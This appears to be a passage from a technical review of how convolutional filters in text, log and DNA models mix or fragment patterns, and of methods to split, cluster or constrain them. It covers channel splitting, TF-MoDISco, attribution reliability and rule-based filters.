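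Evidence on negation is also fairly indirect. *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP* (Koupaee and Wang, 2018) compared two sentences that differed only in the word "not" and found that some filter values reversed sign. The filters were one word wide, so "not" could not lower the score of a neighbouring word. Under max pooling, adding a word can only raise a filter's value or leave it unchanged. The reversals must therefore have come from filters that respond to "not" itself, a different mechanism from the negative slots in the Elec filter.

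A common practice in genomics can hide mixed filters. *Predicting regulatory variants using a dense epigenomic mapped CNN model* compares first-layer filters with a database of protein motifs and, when a filter closely resembles several, keeps only the best match. This makes it impossible to distinguish a filter with one motif from a filter with two. Several matches still don't prove that a filter is mixed, because related proteins often have similar motifs.

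More recently, *NeuronScope* (2026) clustered the examples that activate a neuron in a language model and described each cluster. For one neuron in a Llama model, the three descriptions cover field or attribute access, programming keywords such as "Select", and function names with their parameters. All three are about code, so whether the neuron has one pattern or three depends on how broadly we define a pattern, which clustering can't decide.

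### Splitting an image channel without changing the output

Clustering shows which patterns a filter responds to, but the model still has only one filter for all of them. Researchers who work on image networks have split the unit itself. They usually call this unit a channel, meaning the set of outputs that one filter produces across an image.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) split units "virtually", without changing the network. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most, calculated how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the activation, and grouped the images by these contributions. One unit responded to both hairy dogs and mazes, and the two kinds of image activated it through different units below. To interpret a new image, one finds the group with the most similar contributions.

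This is close to what Jacovi and colleagues did, since slot scores are also contributions to a unit's total. But Dreyer and colleagues also used CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, to measure whether the images within a group looked alike. Grouping by contributions produced more coherent sets than grouping by the activations of the unit's own layer. Nobody has reported a comparable check for clusters of slot scores, although a separate language model could measure how similar the n-grams within a cluster are.

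Dreyer and colleagues set the number of groups in advance, usually to two, so the algorithm would divide even a unit with only one pattern. Mean shift can return a single cluster.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, built the split into the network. They first looked for channels that mattered to at least two image classes but relied on different channels in the layer below for each. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, channel 1660 responded to digital clocks and cauliflowers. They divided the weights that feed such a channel into three sets: those mainly relevant to clocks (A), those mainly relevant to cauliflowers (B) and the rest (S). The original channel, which uses A + B + S, becomes three:

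- a clock channel with the weights A + S
- a cauliflower channel with the weights B + S
- a residual channel with only S, which the next step subtracts.

Adding the first two channels counts S twice, and subtracting the residual corrects this: (A + S) + (B + S) − S = A + B + S. The network's output is unchanged for every image.

Across the mixed channels they examined, the new channels had 114% and 125% of the original activation on images of their own concept, and −9% and −21% on images of the other concept. The residual was close to zero. So the split separates the two classes used to construct it, but a channel might contain further patterns that the class labels don't reveal. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a November survey, includes this kind of inserted layer among current methods for disentangling networks.

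The successor method, from *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for labels. It clusters the contributions from the layer below, using an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself, and replaces the unit with one subunit per cluster. If an input matters clearly more to some clusters than to the others, its weight goes to their subunits. Otherwise all the subunits share the weight equally. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so no residual is needed.

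Bağcı and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, a large image model. A score for the similarity of a unit's top images rose from 36.2 to 64.9, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The alternatives they tried, which only approximately reconstruct the activations, lowered accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. Subunits from different neurons may duplicate one another, and a subunit can have weak or negative values where its pattern is absent, even if its top examples all show that pattern.

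### What a split would require for sequences

No published work tests either method on sequence filters of the kind discussed here. Bağcı and colleagues limit their method to linear layers and to convolutions that cover one position at a time. The arithmetic extends easily to wider filters, because a single window's score is also a weighted sum of its inputs, but several details would have to change.

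Hesse and colleagues look for channels that matter to two classes, but a two-class review model assigns each filter to a single class. Their search would therefore miss the Yelp filter, whose two patterns both indicate a positive review. Clusters of slot scores could define the patterns in place of class labels.

In a model with embeddings, dividing a filter's table of slot scores would also be better than dividing its weights. Each weight affects every word, so removing one to suppress "wrong" would change the score of "super" too. The table has a separate entry for each word in each slot, so the 3.97 for "go" in slot 1 could go to one sub-filter and the 5.84 for "intriguing" in slot 3 to the other. Words that occur in both clusters would have their scores divided between the sub-filters. The two tables would add up to the original, but they would no longer correspond to two ordinary filters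 that share the same embedding.

The sub-filters' scores must be added before ReLU and max pooling. If one sub-filter scores 4 and the other −3, the original filter scores 1, but applying ReLU to each first would give 4 + 0 = 4. Pooling causes a similar problem. The width-4 log filter splits neatly into one sub-filter for *fail, login* in slots 1 and 2 and another for *read, delete* in slots 3 and 4. This is what they give for the log *fail, login, login, read, read, read, delete*:

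| Window | *fail, login* sub-filter | *read, delete* sub-filter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| fail, login, login, read | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| login, login, read, read | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| login, read, read, read | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| read, read, read, delete | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Highest value** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

The original filter's pooled value is 4. Pooling each sub-filter separately and adding the results gives 8, because their best matches are in different windows. Pooling separately might give a better model, since it could register both patterns in one log, but it would be a different model whose accuracy would need to be tested separately.

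The second window also scores 4, even though it contains neither complete pattern, because it combines *login* from one with *read* from the other. Splitting the filter preserves every score, so it shows where this 4 comes from but can't remove it. Likewise, "go wrong intriguing" would still score 13.93 in the Yelp filter, with 8.09 from one sub-filter and 5.84 from the other.

Finally, each sub-filter would need its own threshold. Adding 1 to every score from one sub-filter and subtracting 1 from every score from the other leaves the sum unchanged, so there is no unique way to divide the original threshold between them. Bağcı and colleagues divide the bias in proportion to each subunit's average share of the weights, which is a convention. It affects which n-grams count as matches for a sub-filter, but not how the sub-filter ranks them.

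## When one pattern is spread over several filters

A filter can also detect only part of a pattern. Its top n-grams may share just a short piece, such as the three letters GTG, which other filters and later layers complete. Clustering those n-grams can't recover the rest of the pattern, because the filter doesn't contain it. This problem mainly affects networks with several layers, which are standard in genomics, so the evidence here comes from DNA.

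### How later layers join the fragments

Koo and Eddy explain the mechanism with two first-layer filters, one that has learned GTG and one that has learned CAC. The network has to distinguish the longer patterns CACGTG, GTGCAC and CACNNNGTG, where N stands for any letter. All three contain both fragments and differ only in the fragments' order and spacing.

Max pooling determines how much of that information reaches the second layer. Suppose the network keeps each filter's highest score in every block of three positions. A second-layer filter that covers three blocks then receives these matches:

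| Pattern | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACGTG | CAC | GTG | none |
| GTGCAC | GTG | CAC | none |
| CACNNNGTG | CAC | none | GTG |

The rows all differ, so three second-layer filters can detect the three patterns, although no first-layer filter holds a whole one. A one-letter gap is harder to handle because CACNGTG produces the same row as CACGTG at two of the three starting positions within a block, and the same row as CACNNNGTG at the third. To distinguish these patterns, the network would need additional filters or filters that hold more of each pattern.

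With blocks of 20 positions, both fragments usually fall in the same block. The second layer then receives two high values but no information about the fragments' order or the distance between them. For CACGTG and GTGCAC, this happens at 17 of the 20 starting positions.

Koo and Eddy argue that what the first layer learns depends on whether later layers can assemble fragments of a pattern. If they can, the network's errors become small while the filters still hold only fragments, and further training changes the filters little. If they can't, the errors persist until the filters hold whole patterns. Koo and Eddy call the first outcome a distributed representation and the second a localist representation.

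### Changing the pooling size

Koo and Eddy tested this on the artificial DNA described earlier, in which they had planted known motifs. The network had to predict which of 12 proteins' motifs each 200-letter sequence contained. It had 30 first-layer filters of width 19, then 128 second-layer filters of width 5 and a fully connected layer. When they made the first pooling blocks larger, they made the second ones smaller, so that the fully connected layer always received the same number of values.

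They compared each first-layer filter's logo with JASPAR, a database of known motifs, using a program called Tomtom. These are averages over five training runs:

| First pooling size | AUROC | Filters that match any database motif | Filters that match a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 99% | 97% |
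| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 93% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% |

AUROC is the probability that the network scores a random sequence with a given motif higher than a random sequence without it, so guessing gives 0.5. As the pooling size increases from 2 to 25, AUROC hardly changes, but the share of filters that match a planted motif rises from almost none to almost all. AUROC therefore does not show whether the first-layer filters hold whole patterns.

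In the network without pooling, the whole motifs were in the second layer, where 85% of filters matched a planted motif. Koo and Eddy then added a third convolutional layer and moved the wide pooling after it. The share of filters matching a planted motif was then 0% in the first layer, 0.6% in the second and 89% in the third. In both networks, most whole motifs appeared in the last layer before the wide pooling.

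Two more networks separate the effect of pooling size from the effect of assembly. One used blocks of 50 positions but started a new block every two positions, so the second layer received as many values as with a pooling size of 2. The match behind each value could still be anywhere in its block, and 89% of filters matched a planted motif, although AUROC fell to 0.921. The other network kept the pooling size at 2, but its second-layer filters had one slot instead of five, so they could not combine neighbouring blocks. In that network, 75% of filters matched a planted motif. Limiting how well later layers can assemble fragments can therefore lead filters to learn whole motifs even with small pooling blocks.

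### Filter width and the number of filters

A filter wide enough to hold a whole motif may still learn only part of it. Filters of width 19 mostly held fragments when the pooling size was 2, while filters only 9 letters wide matched planted motifs 98% of the time when the pooling size was 25. Some of those motifs were longer than 9 letters, so a matching filter can cover only part of a motif.

Filters of width 3 were too short to hold the planted motifs, and none matched one. The network still reached an AUROC of 0.968 with a pooling size of 2, but only 0.648 with a pooling size of 50, where the later layers could not put the motif fragments together.

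Adding filters produced more matches but also more filters without one. With a pooling size of 25, 98% of 30 filters (about 29) matched a planted motif, compared with 89% of 120 (about 106). Koo and Eddy's explanation is that filters with lucky starting weights learn the motifs first. The errors then shrink, leaving the other filters little to learn from.

There were only 12 proteins, so most of the 106 filters must have been near-duplicates. The number of filters that match a motif is also a poor measure of its importance. The motifs in this data were about equally common, and Koo and Eddy think the number of filters per motif varied because some motifs are harder to find from a random start.

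### The same test on real DNA

Koo and Eddy repeated the experiment on 1,000-letter stretches of the human genome, each with a measured binding site for at least one of the 12 proteins. Real DNA has no planted motifs to compare the filters with, so they counted filters that matched a known motif of one of those proteins.

| First pooling size | AUROC | Area under the precision–recall curve | Filters that match a relevant motif |
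|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.918 | 0.626 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.911 | 0.609 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.907 | 0.601 | 51% |
| 25 | 0.903 | 0.580 | 75% |

The precision–recall measure depends more on how many of the network's positive predictions are correct, and it shows more clearly that performance is worse with whole-motif filters. A network can combine fragments from a few filters into many patterns, but its first layer can't represent more whole motifs than it has filters. With a pooling size of 25, the network had difficulty finding the motifs of three proteins when it had 30 filters, but found them when it had 120.

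The larger network also reached 0.637 on the precision–recall measure, slightly above the network without pooling. The larger network had an advantage in this comparison, because the one without pooling had only 30 first-layer filters.

*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, a 2026 review by Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, still concludes that first-layer filters don't reliably learn motifs unless the network's design encourages it. Koo is its senior author, so the review isn't independent confirmation.

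The one-layer text classifiers discussed earlier pool over the whole text, the largest possible block. By Koo and Eddy's reasoning, these classifiers' filters should hold whole phrases wherever word order within the phrase matters. But the DNA experiments don't test this, and a text classifier can often do well by detecting only single words.

### False matches in motif databases

Koo and Eddy's results also show how misleading a database match can be. With a pooling size of 2, 24% of filters matched a motif in JASPAR, but only 0.7% matched a planted motif. Over five runs of 30 filters, that is 36 filters with a match, only one of them correct. The planted motifs were the only useful patterns in the data, so naming filters by their matches would have given the other 35 the name of a protein irrelevant to the task.

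Chance alone would probably not produce so many false matches. At Tomtom's cut-off, the expected number of chance matches was 0.1 per filter, or about 15 for 150 filters. Fragments of real motifs may resemble other real motifs more often than random patterns do.

This weakens some of the earlier evidence for reading filters as motif detectors. In the Basset network, 45% of first-layer filters matched a known motif. The network trained on artificial data with a pooling size of 4 had the same match rate, but only 13% of its filters matched a planted motif. The two networks had different training data, so we can't infer how many of Basset's matches were wrong. But a 45% match rate is weak evidence that 45% of the filters hold the motifs the network needs.

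Even a filter with a real motif can get the wrong name. *Mapping functional non-coding variation in individual human genomes* reports that small differences in letter frequencies can change which database motif ranks first. It therefore uses a weighted vote among the top five matches to assign each motif to a family of similar ones. *Predictive analyses of regulatory sequences with EUGENe*, a paper on a software toolkit for DNA models, also warns that Tomtom can mislabel filters.

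### Reading across all the filters

Attribution methods can reveal a pattern spread over several filters because they score each position in a sequence by how much it affects the network's output. The simplest, in silico mutagenesis, changes each letter in turn and records how much the prediction changes. If a network detects CACGTG by combining a CAC filter with a GTG filter, changing any of the six letters should lower the output. All six therefore stand out together, even though neither filter holds the whole pattern.

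These scores describe one sequence at a time. To find patterns that recur, researchers often use TF-MoDISco, which the *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* describes in detail. Leaving out the steps for models with several outputs, it works like this:

1. Calculate an attribution score for every position, and estimate what the score would be if the position held each of the other three letters.
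2. Add up the scores in a sliding window. Keep windows with much larger totals than windows from shuffled sequences, and cut out each one with some of the letters around it. These segments are called seqlets.
3. Measure how similar the seqlets are, trying different alignments and both strands of the DNA.
4. Cluster similar seqlets, then align and average each cluster to produce a motif.
5. Split clusters that seem to contain two motifs, merge near-duplicates and break up clusters with fewer than 30 seqlets.

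Step 3 uses a measure designed for noisy scores. For two aligned seqlets with scores xᵢ and yᵢ, the similarity is

Σ sᵢ min(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|) / Σ max(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|)

where sᵢ is 1 if the two scores have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. Take a seqlet with scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). It agrees with (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) at one position and with (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1) at the other six. Ordinary correlation rates the one-position match higher, at 0.98 against 0.87, because the 4 dominates the calculation. The measure above gives 4/11 and 7/11, so it favours the seqlet that agrees at six positions.

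In principle, this approach can join a pattern that is spread over several filters and put two patterns from one mixed filter into separate clusters. But it describes the network as a whole, so tracing a motif on the list to a particular filter takes further work.

By default, if fewer than 3% of windows pass the comparison with shuffled sequences, the software lowers the cut-off until 3% do. A network that relies on no short pattern would therefore still produce seqlets, and only the later steps could remove them.

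### Duplicates, missed motifs and spurious ones

*A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) reports the comparison least favorable to TF-MoDISco, while proposing a rival network whose training discourages overlapping filters. The team trained an ordinary three-layer network on artificial sequences with a single planted motif, that of the protein SPI1. TF-MoDISco returned 17 versions of the motif and 10 patterns that matched nothing planted.

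On five real datasets, it missed 11 of 18 relevant motifs and returned 99 irrelevant patterns. Reading the same networks' first-layer filters missed 7 motifs and returned 12 irrelevant patterns. The counts of irrelevant patterns are not a fair comparison, however, because the networks had only 8 or 20 filters each and could not have produced 99 patterns.

On artificial data, however, TF-MoDISco recovered the motifs more accurately. In all 11 comparisons, its best version was closer to the planted motif than the best filter was. The largest difference was for the two halves of the REST protein's binding site, where the best filters scored 0.43 and 0.74 and TF-MoDISco scored 8.0 and 10.7. Each extra point means a tenfold lower estimated rate of false matches. A score of 0.43 therefore corresponds to a rate of about 37%, but Tseng and colleagues still counted that filter as having found the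 motif.

Some motifs may have been missed because Tseng and colleagues used at most 10,000 seqlets, and a sample that small could easily miss rare motifs. *ChromBPNet*, which presents a network that predicts DNA accessibility, used 1,000,000 for its main analyses and 50,000 for quality checks. The networks may also never have learned the missed motifs, since their accuracy on the real datasets was only 73–78%.

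A larger sample would not remove the duplicates, but researchers can merge them afterwards. *CREsted*, a package for modelling DNA that controls gene activity, merges similar patterns from different runs and keeps the most informative version. It also discards patterns that appear only once and carry little information.

### How far to trust the attribution scores

The scores used for clustering are noisy. Nagai and colleagues point out that training rewards accurate predictions, not smooth responses to small changes in a sequence. Gradient-based methods have a further problem because they estimate the effect of changing a letter by a tiny fraction, which is impossible in real DNA. Statistical corrections can reduce this noise.

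Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five attribution methods on three large DNA models that they had trained to predict where five proteins bind. No two methods had an average rank correlation above 0.4 across the models and proteins. When only the 20 highest-scoring positions from each method were compared, the two methods that agreed most had a Jaccard similarity (the number of positions in both lists divided by the number in at least one) of 0.494.

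Two lists of 20 positions with that similarity share about 13, or two-thirds, whereas Zhou and colleagues interpret it as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. The low correlations are also less worrying than they look, because they cover the whole sequence and most positions probably have little effect on the prediction.

Their comparison with known binding sites gave more worrying results. For each sequence, they took the stretch with the highest total score and measured how much of the known site it covered. In one of the models, coverage was good for the protein CTCF, lower for MAX and GATA1, and close to zero for SP1 and TBP.

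Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, repeated the measurement on their own models and corrected it for chance. Longer motifs overlap a random stretch more often, and the sites tend to be near the middle of the sequence. With s for the average coverage and π for the coverage expected by chance, the corrected score is (s − π)/(1 − π):

| Protein | Coverage | Expected by chance | Corrected score |
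|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

Attribution recovered three of the five motifs far more often than expected by chance. Its failures on TBP and SP1 were probably due to the task. A simple classifier based on counts of short k-mers did almost as well as the full model, and random sequences scored higher than real binding sites (0.983 against 0.745 for TBP). The models could apparently classify sequences without using the motif, so an accurate attribution method would not have highlighted it.

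Han and Kim also found that coverage in any one sequence was usually close to 0 or close to 1. That is encouraging for TF-MoDISco, which needs the scores to be right only in enough sequences to form a cluster. But errors that recur in many sequences could also form clusters, and neither study tested the clustering step.

A little direct evidence suggests that clustering evens out differences between attribution methods. *Predicting mean ribosome load for 5’UTR of any length using deep learning* ran TF-MoDISco on scores from gradient times input and from DeepLIFT, and found the same motifs. The two methods are closely related, so this was an easy test.

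*ExplaiNN* (Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues, 2023) compared filter reading and clustering on the same trained network, DanQ, which has a convolutional layer followed by a recurrent one. The data covered 50 proteins with 33 distinct types of binding motif. Reading DanQ's filters recovered 19 of the 33, and TF-MoDISco with DeepLIFT scores recovered 20. Recovering the extra motif takes longer, since Tseng and colleagues estimate that the attribution and clustering steps typically take more than ten times as long as training the network. But a rough match and a complete motif count equally in these totals, so the totals would not reflect the kind of improvement that TF-MoDISco showed on the two halves of the REST site.

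## Training filters to hold one pattern each

Clustering and attribution both try to separate the patterns that a trained network has learned. The alternative is to constrain training so that filters mix fewer patterns in the first place. A constraint can apply to the weights within a filter, to the overlap between filters, or to the layers that combine their outputs. Constrained training can't explain a model that already exists, because it produces a new network that may rely on different patterns.

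### One event per slot

The most direct way to stop a filter from mixing patterns is to train each of its slots to respond mainly to one event. In *Predictive Sequential Pattern Mining via Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jiang and Bosch (2021) did this for logs of student activity, such as watching a video or posting to a forum. Their network takes five consecutive events as one-hot vectors and predicts the next event. It has 25 filters of width 3 and no biases.

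Two penalties, added to the prediction loss, shape each slot. If w(x) is the weight of event x in the slot, they are

(1 − Σ w(x)³)² and Σ |w(x)|

The first is lowest when the cubes of the weights add up to 1, and the second is lowest when all the weights are zero. Jiang and Bosch multiplied the first by 0.075 and the second by 0.0075. For a slot with four possible events, this gives:

| Weights in the slot | First penalty | Second penalty | Weighted total |
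|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0075 |
| 0.79, 0.79, 0, 0 | 0.0002 | 1.58 | 0.0119 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.0497 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0750 |

A single weight of 1 gives the lowest penalty. The penalty needs the cubes because, with a plain sum, two weights of 0.5 would be penalized no more than one weight of 1. A filter trained this way on logs might have a weight of 1 for *fail* in slot 1 and for *login* in slot 2, so it would score 2 for *fail, login* and at most 1 for any other pair.

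Jiang and Bosch found that training often got stuck if the penalties applied from the start. This may be because the cube of a small weight is tiny, so the first penalty barely pushes the weight up, while the second pulls it down at a constant rate. With these settings, if the other weights in a slot are zero, a weight below about 0.13 shrinks to zero unless the prediction loss keeps it up. Jiang and Bosch therefore trained for five epochs (passes through the data) without penalties, then phased them in over ten more, which let the useful weights grow first.

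To test the patterns, they ran the trained filters over each student's whole log, summarised each filter's scores with statistics such as the maximum and the spread, and used these to predict grades. For comparison, they used the 25 most frequent three-event patterns found by CM-SPAM, a standard pattern-mining algorithm. These are the average correlations between predicted and actual grades:

| Patterns | Five lab sessions, University of Genoa | Seven Open University courses |
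|---|---|---|
| Most frequent (CM-SPAM) | 0.232 | 0.387 |
| Constrained filters, no warm-up | 0.321 | 0.440 |
| Constrained filters, with warm-up | 0.362 | 0.474 |
| Unconstrained filters | 0.315 | 0.474 |

The constrained filters outperformed frequent patterns and, on the Open University data, matched the unconstrained filters exactly. (Jiang and Bosch report a gain of 0.101 over CM-SPAM there, but their figures for the seven courses give 0.086.) The Genoa results are much less certain because that dataset has only 100 students, a third of them in the test set, and the correlation for the constrained filters ranges from −0.09 in one session to 0.79 in the next.

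A penalty encourages single-event slots but doesn't guarantee them. *Hamming Encoder* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) does guarantee them. Each filter keeps a set of underlying weights, but whenever the network computes a score, it uses 1 in place of the largest weight in each slot and 0 in place of the others. A tiny change to an underlying weight usually leaves these 0s and 1s the same, so the true gradient is almost always zero. Training therefore calculates corrections for the 0s and 1s and applies them to the underlying weights.

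Each filter then represents exactly one k-mer, and its score for a window is the number of slots where the window matches that k-mer. For the filter CBA and the sequence CACBA, the windows CAC, ACB and CBA score 1, 0 and 3, and max pooling keeps the 3.

Dong and colleagues had earlier tried rounding every weight to 0 or 1, which makes a mixed filter easier to read, but they found that one filter could still hold several patterns. For example, a log filter could have 1s for *fail* and *read* in slot 1 and for *login* and *delete* in slot 2. It would give the top score to *fail, login* and *read, delete*, but also to the hybrids *fail, delete* and *read, login*.

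On 11 benchmark datasets, the one-k-mer network averaged 80.3% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for an ordinary convolutional network with the same settings. The lead comes entirely from three of the four smallest datasets, with 160, 200 and 424 sequences, where the constraint raised accuracy by 9.4, 4.4 and 18.7 percentage points. On the other eight, it lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on average and by 7.0 points in the worst case. Dong and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting, which makes sense for datasets this small.

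The method also requires an event in every slot, so no filter can represent "*fail*, then anything, then *login*". Each filter's single k-mer describes only the filter's best match. A width-5 filter still scores 4 for any window with one wrong event, and the final layer can use that score in its prediction.

### Counting only exact matches

Removing partial credit requires a change to the output layer. Pinto and Paquette made that change in *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors*, their work on students who game their learning software, for example by guessing repeatedly or requesting hints until the answer appears. Their data came from 59 students using an algebra tutor for a school year. An expert had labelled 10,397 short clips of activity, 6.8% of them as gaming. The network used only the 85% of clips that had exactly five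 actions.

Each action in this dataset is a set of yes-or-no features, such as "asked for help", "incorrect" and "similar to the previous answer". A filter covers three consecutive actions and has one weight per feature per action. Four penalties shape these weights:

- The first is the sum of |w² − w| over all the weights, which is zero only if every weight is 0 or 1. Jiang and Bosch had introduced it for logs in which several events happen at once.
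- The second grows quickly once a slot has more than a set number of active features (features with a weight of 1).
- The third applies when a slot requires more than one of "help", "correct" and "incorrect", since every action is exactly one of these.
- The fourth applies when a slot combines features of help requests with features of answers, because no action can have both.

The last two penalties discourage filters that could never match anything. Without them, a filter might match only an action that is both a help request and a wrong answer.

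After max pooling, the output layer divides each filter's score by the sum of that filter's weights. A filter with four active features gets 4/4 = 1 if a window has all four and 3/4 = 0.75 if one is missing. A steep curve then turns values of about 0.99 and above into nearly 1 and lower values into nearly 0. The last step gives almost all the weight to the largest result, so the network predicts "gaming" if at least one filter matches exactly and "not gaming" if none does.

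This design also prevents a filter from mixing patterns. A feature with a weight of 0 has no effect on the filter's output, so every input the filter matches has all of the filter's active features. The final layer has no learned weights, so everything the network learned is in the filters.

### From 102,400 filters to 132

Exact matching makes training difficult because a near miss and a complete mismatch both give almost 0, which leaves little gradient. Pinto and Paquette therefore began with an ordinary final layer and gradually shifted its influence to the exact-match layer. They phased in the penalties one at a time, and the order mattered. If they pushed the weights towards 0 and 1 too early, the weights could hardly change afterwards. If they introduced exact matching too late, it was hard to get the filters to match any real input.

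Even so, learning eventually stopped. Pinto and Paquette worked around this by training in 50 "eras" of 200 epochs each. After each era, they restarted the penalties and replaced two kinds of filter with new random ones: empty filters and those with a precision below 0.3. A filter's precision is the share of the clips it matches that the expert had labelled as gaming. They also saved the filters from every era and narrowed down the collection:

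| Step | Filters left |
|---|---|
| 2,048 filters from each of 50 eras | 102,400 |
| Keep those with a precision above 0.3 | 25,981 |
| Remove exact duplicates | 1,359 |
| Remove special cases of more general filters | 210 |
| Keep the most precise, up to the number that works best on validation data | 132 |

A filter is a special case of another if it has all of the other's active features, because the other then matches every clip that it matches. Pinto and Paquette were surprised that only 5.2% of the precise filters were distinct, and suggest that the constraints may have been too strict. But successful filters carried over from one era to the next, so much of the repetition came from the training procedure itself.

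The natural comparison is with 13 patterns that researchers had written earlier by asking an expert to reason aloud about the same kind of clip. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the expert's labels and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| | Network | Expert-written patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns | 132 | 13 |
| Kappa on training data | 0.541 | 0.430 |
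| Kappa on test data | 0.319 | 0.330 |
| Precision on test data | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| Recall on test data | 0.422 | 0.528 |

The network nearly matches the expert patterns on new data. It finds a smaller share of the gaming clips (lower recall), but a slightly smaller share of its alarms are false. Kappa falls by 0.222 between training and test data for the network and by only 0.100 for the expert patterns, which suggests that the network overfit, although Pinto and Paquette take the test result as evidence that it did not.

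Pinto and Paquette did not train an unconstrained network on the same clips, so it is unknown how much the constraints reduced performance. For context, an earlier model that used machine learning without the expert's features had a test kappa of 0.218, and an earlier ensemble of simple classifiers with features based on the expert's reasoning reached 0.376.

### Are these filters easy to understand?

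None of the 132 filters reproduced an expert pattern. On average, turning a filter into an expert pattern would require changing 13.5 of its 0s and 1s, and only three pairs were within five changes of each other. The learned filters also have many more active features, with a mean of 12.0 compared with 4.9 for the expert patterns that cover three actions.

One expert pattern matches a student who asks for help while looking for the last hint, then gives a wrong answer, then gives a similar wrong answer. This pattern has five features, and the student's motive is easy to guess. A typical learned filter has more than twice as many features, about four for each action.

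Each filter is easy to understand on its own. When one matches, its features are the complete reason for the prediction, and a teacher could check each feature against the log. The whole model is harder to understand because its 132 filters have 12 features each, or about 1,600 conditions in total, while the 13 expert patterns have fewer than 70. A long pattern also matches fewer clips, so each filter accounts for less of what students do.

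Some of the conditions may be unnecessary. If a feature is always present when the other 11 are, removing it would shorten the explanation without changing any predictions. The second penalty discourages crowded slots, but the clean-up compares whole filters and doesn't test whether single features can be removed. Testing each feature would take little compute and might bring the average much closer to the expert's. Pinto and Paquette planned to test their explanations on people but had not yet done so.

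### Filters written as logical rules

Exact matching needs a separate filter for every variant of a pattern. Collery, Bonnard and colleagues (2023), in *Neural-Based Classification Rule Learning for Sequential Data*, allow several patterns in one filter but make the filter list them. Their convolutional rule network replaces the filter's weighted sum with a logical formula that it applies to every window. The formula has three layers:

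1. For each slot, an OR over events, such as "*fail* or *delete*".
2. Several ANDs, each of which combines conditions on different slots.
3. An OR over the ANDs.

With conditions that are either 0 or 1, OR is min(number of true conditions, 1), and AND is 1 − min(number of false conditions, 1). A formula for the log could be "(*fail* then *login*) or (*read* then *delete*)":

| Window | *fail* then *login* | *read* then *delete* | Result |
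|---|---|---|---|
| fail, login | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| read, delete | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| fail, delete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| read, login | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary filter that accepts the first two pairs must also accept at least one of the hybrids. The formula rejects both hybrids because it evaluates each AND separately before combining the results. It is in effect a small network with a hidden layer, so the restriction on single filters doesn't apply to it.

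Another OR combines the results from all the windows. In the "global" version of the network, a match counts anywhere in the sequence. In the "local" version, the network also learns which positions count, so a rule can require C exactly four events before the end. During training, continuous values replace the 0s and 1s, and the loss includes a small penalty on the number of conditions in the rule. Pruning also removes weights that are small relative to the largest one, with a cut-off that rises over time.

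Collery and colleagues tested the network on artificial sequences of the letters A to F, labelled by rules they chose. One rule was "A six places before the end and C four places before it, or B five places before the end and C three places before it". With balanced classes, the local version recovered this rule exactly. The global version can't specify positions, and one of its rules was roughly "A or B, then anything, then C", which merges the two patterns.

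On the rule "B followed by D, anywhere", both versions were over 95% accurate, but the local version used more than 60 conditions on average, while the global one used fewer than 10. Getting a readable rule therefore depends on choosing a form that suits the data.

The network also performed poorly on rare classes. When only 1.5% or 3.6% of the sequences were positive, most runs ended with an empty rule that labelled everything negative. This is a serious weakness for fraud detection, which Collery and colleagues suggest as a possible use.

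On real data, the rules were accurate but long. The dataset has 949 peptides (short chains of amino acids), and the task is to separate a class labelled "inactive-virtual", which makes up 79% of them, from the rest. These are averages over ten runs:

| Version | Window | Pruning | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 3 | from the start | 85.3% | 67.3% | 19 |
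| Global | 6 | after 30 epochs | 91.0% | 82.0% | 97 |
| Global | 6 | none | 91.2% | 81.8% | 220 |
| Local | 6 | none | 92.1% | 83.5% | about 3,900 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for the two classes, so always guessing the larger class would score 50%. The best rules do about as well as an earlier method that reached about 92% accuracy without readable rules. But the local version needs about 40 times as many conditions as the pruned global version to gain 1.1 points.

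Even a short rule can be hard to interpret. One learned rule accepts any of nine amino acids, then any three, then any of ten. If all 20 amino acids were equally common, nearly every peptide of average length would match it somewhere. We may therefore learn more from the rule about the few peptides that fail to match than about a pattern shared by those that do.

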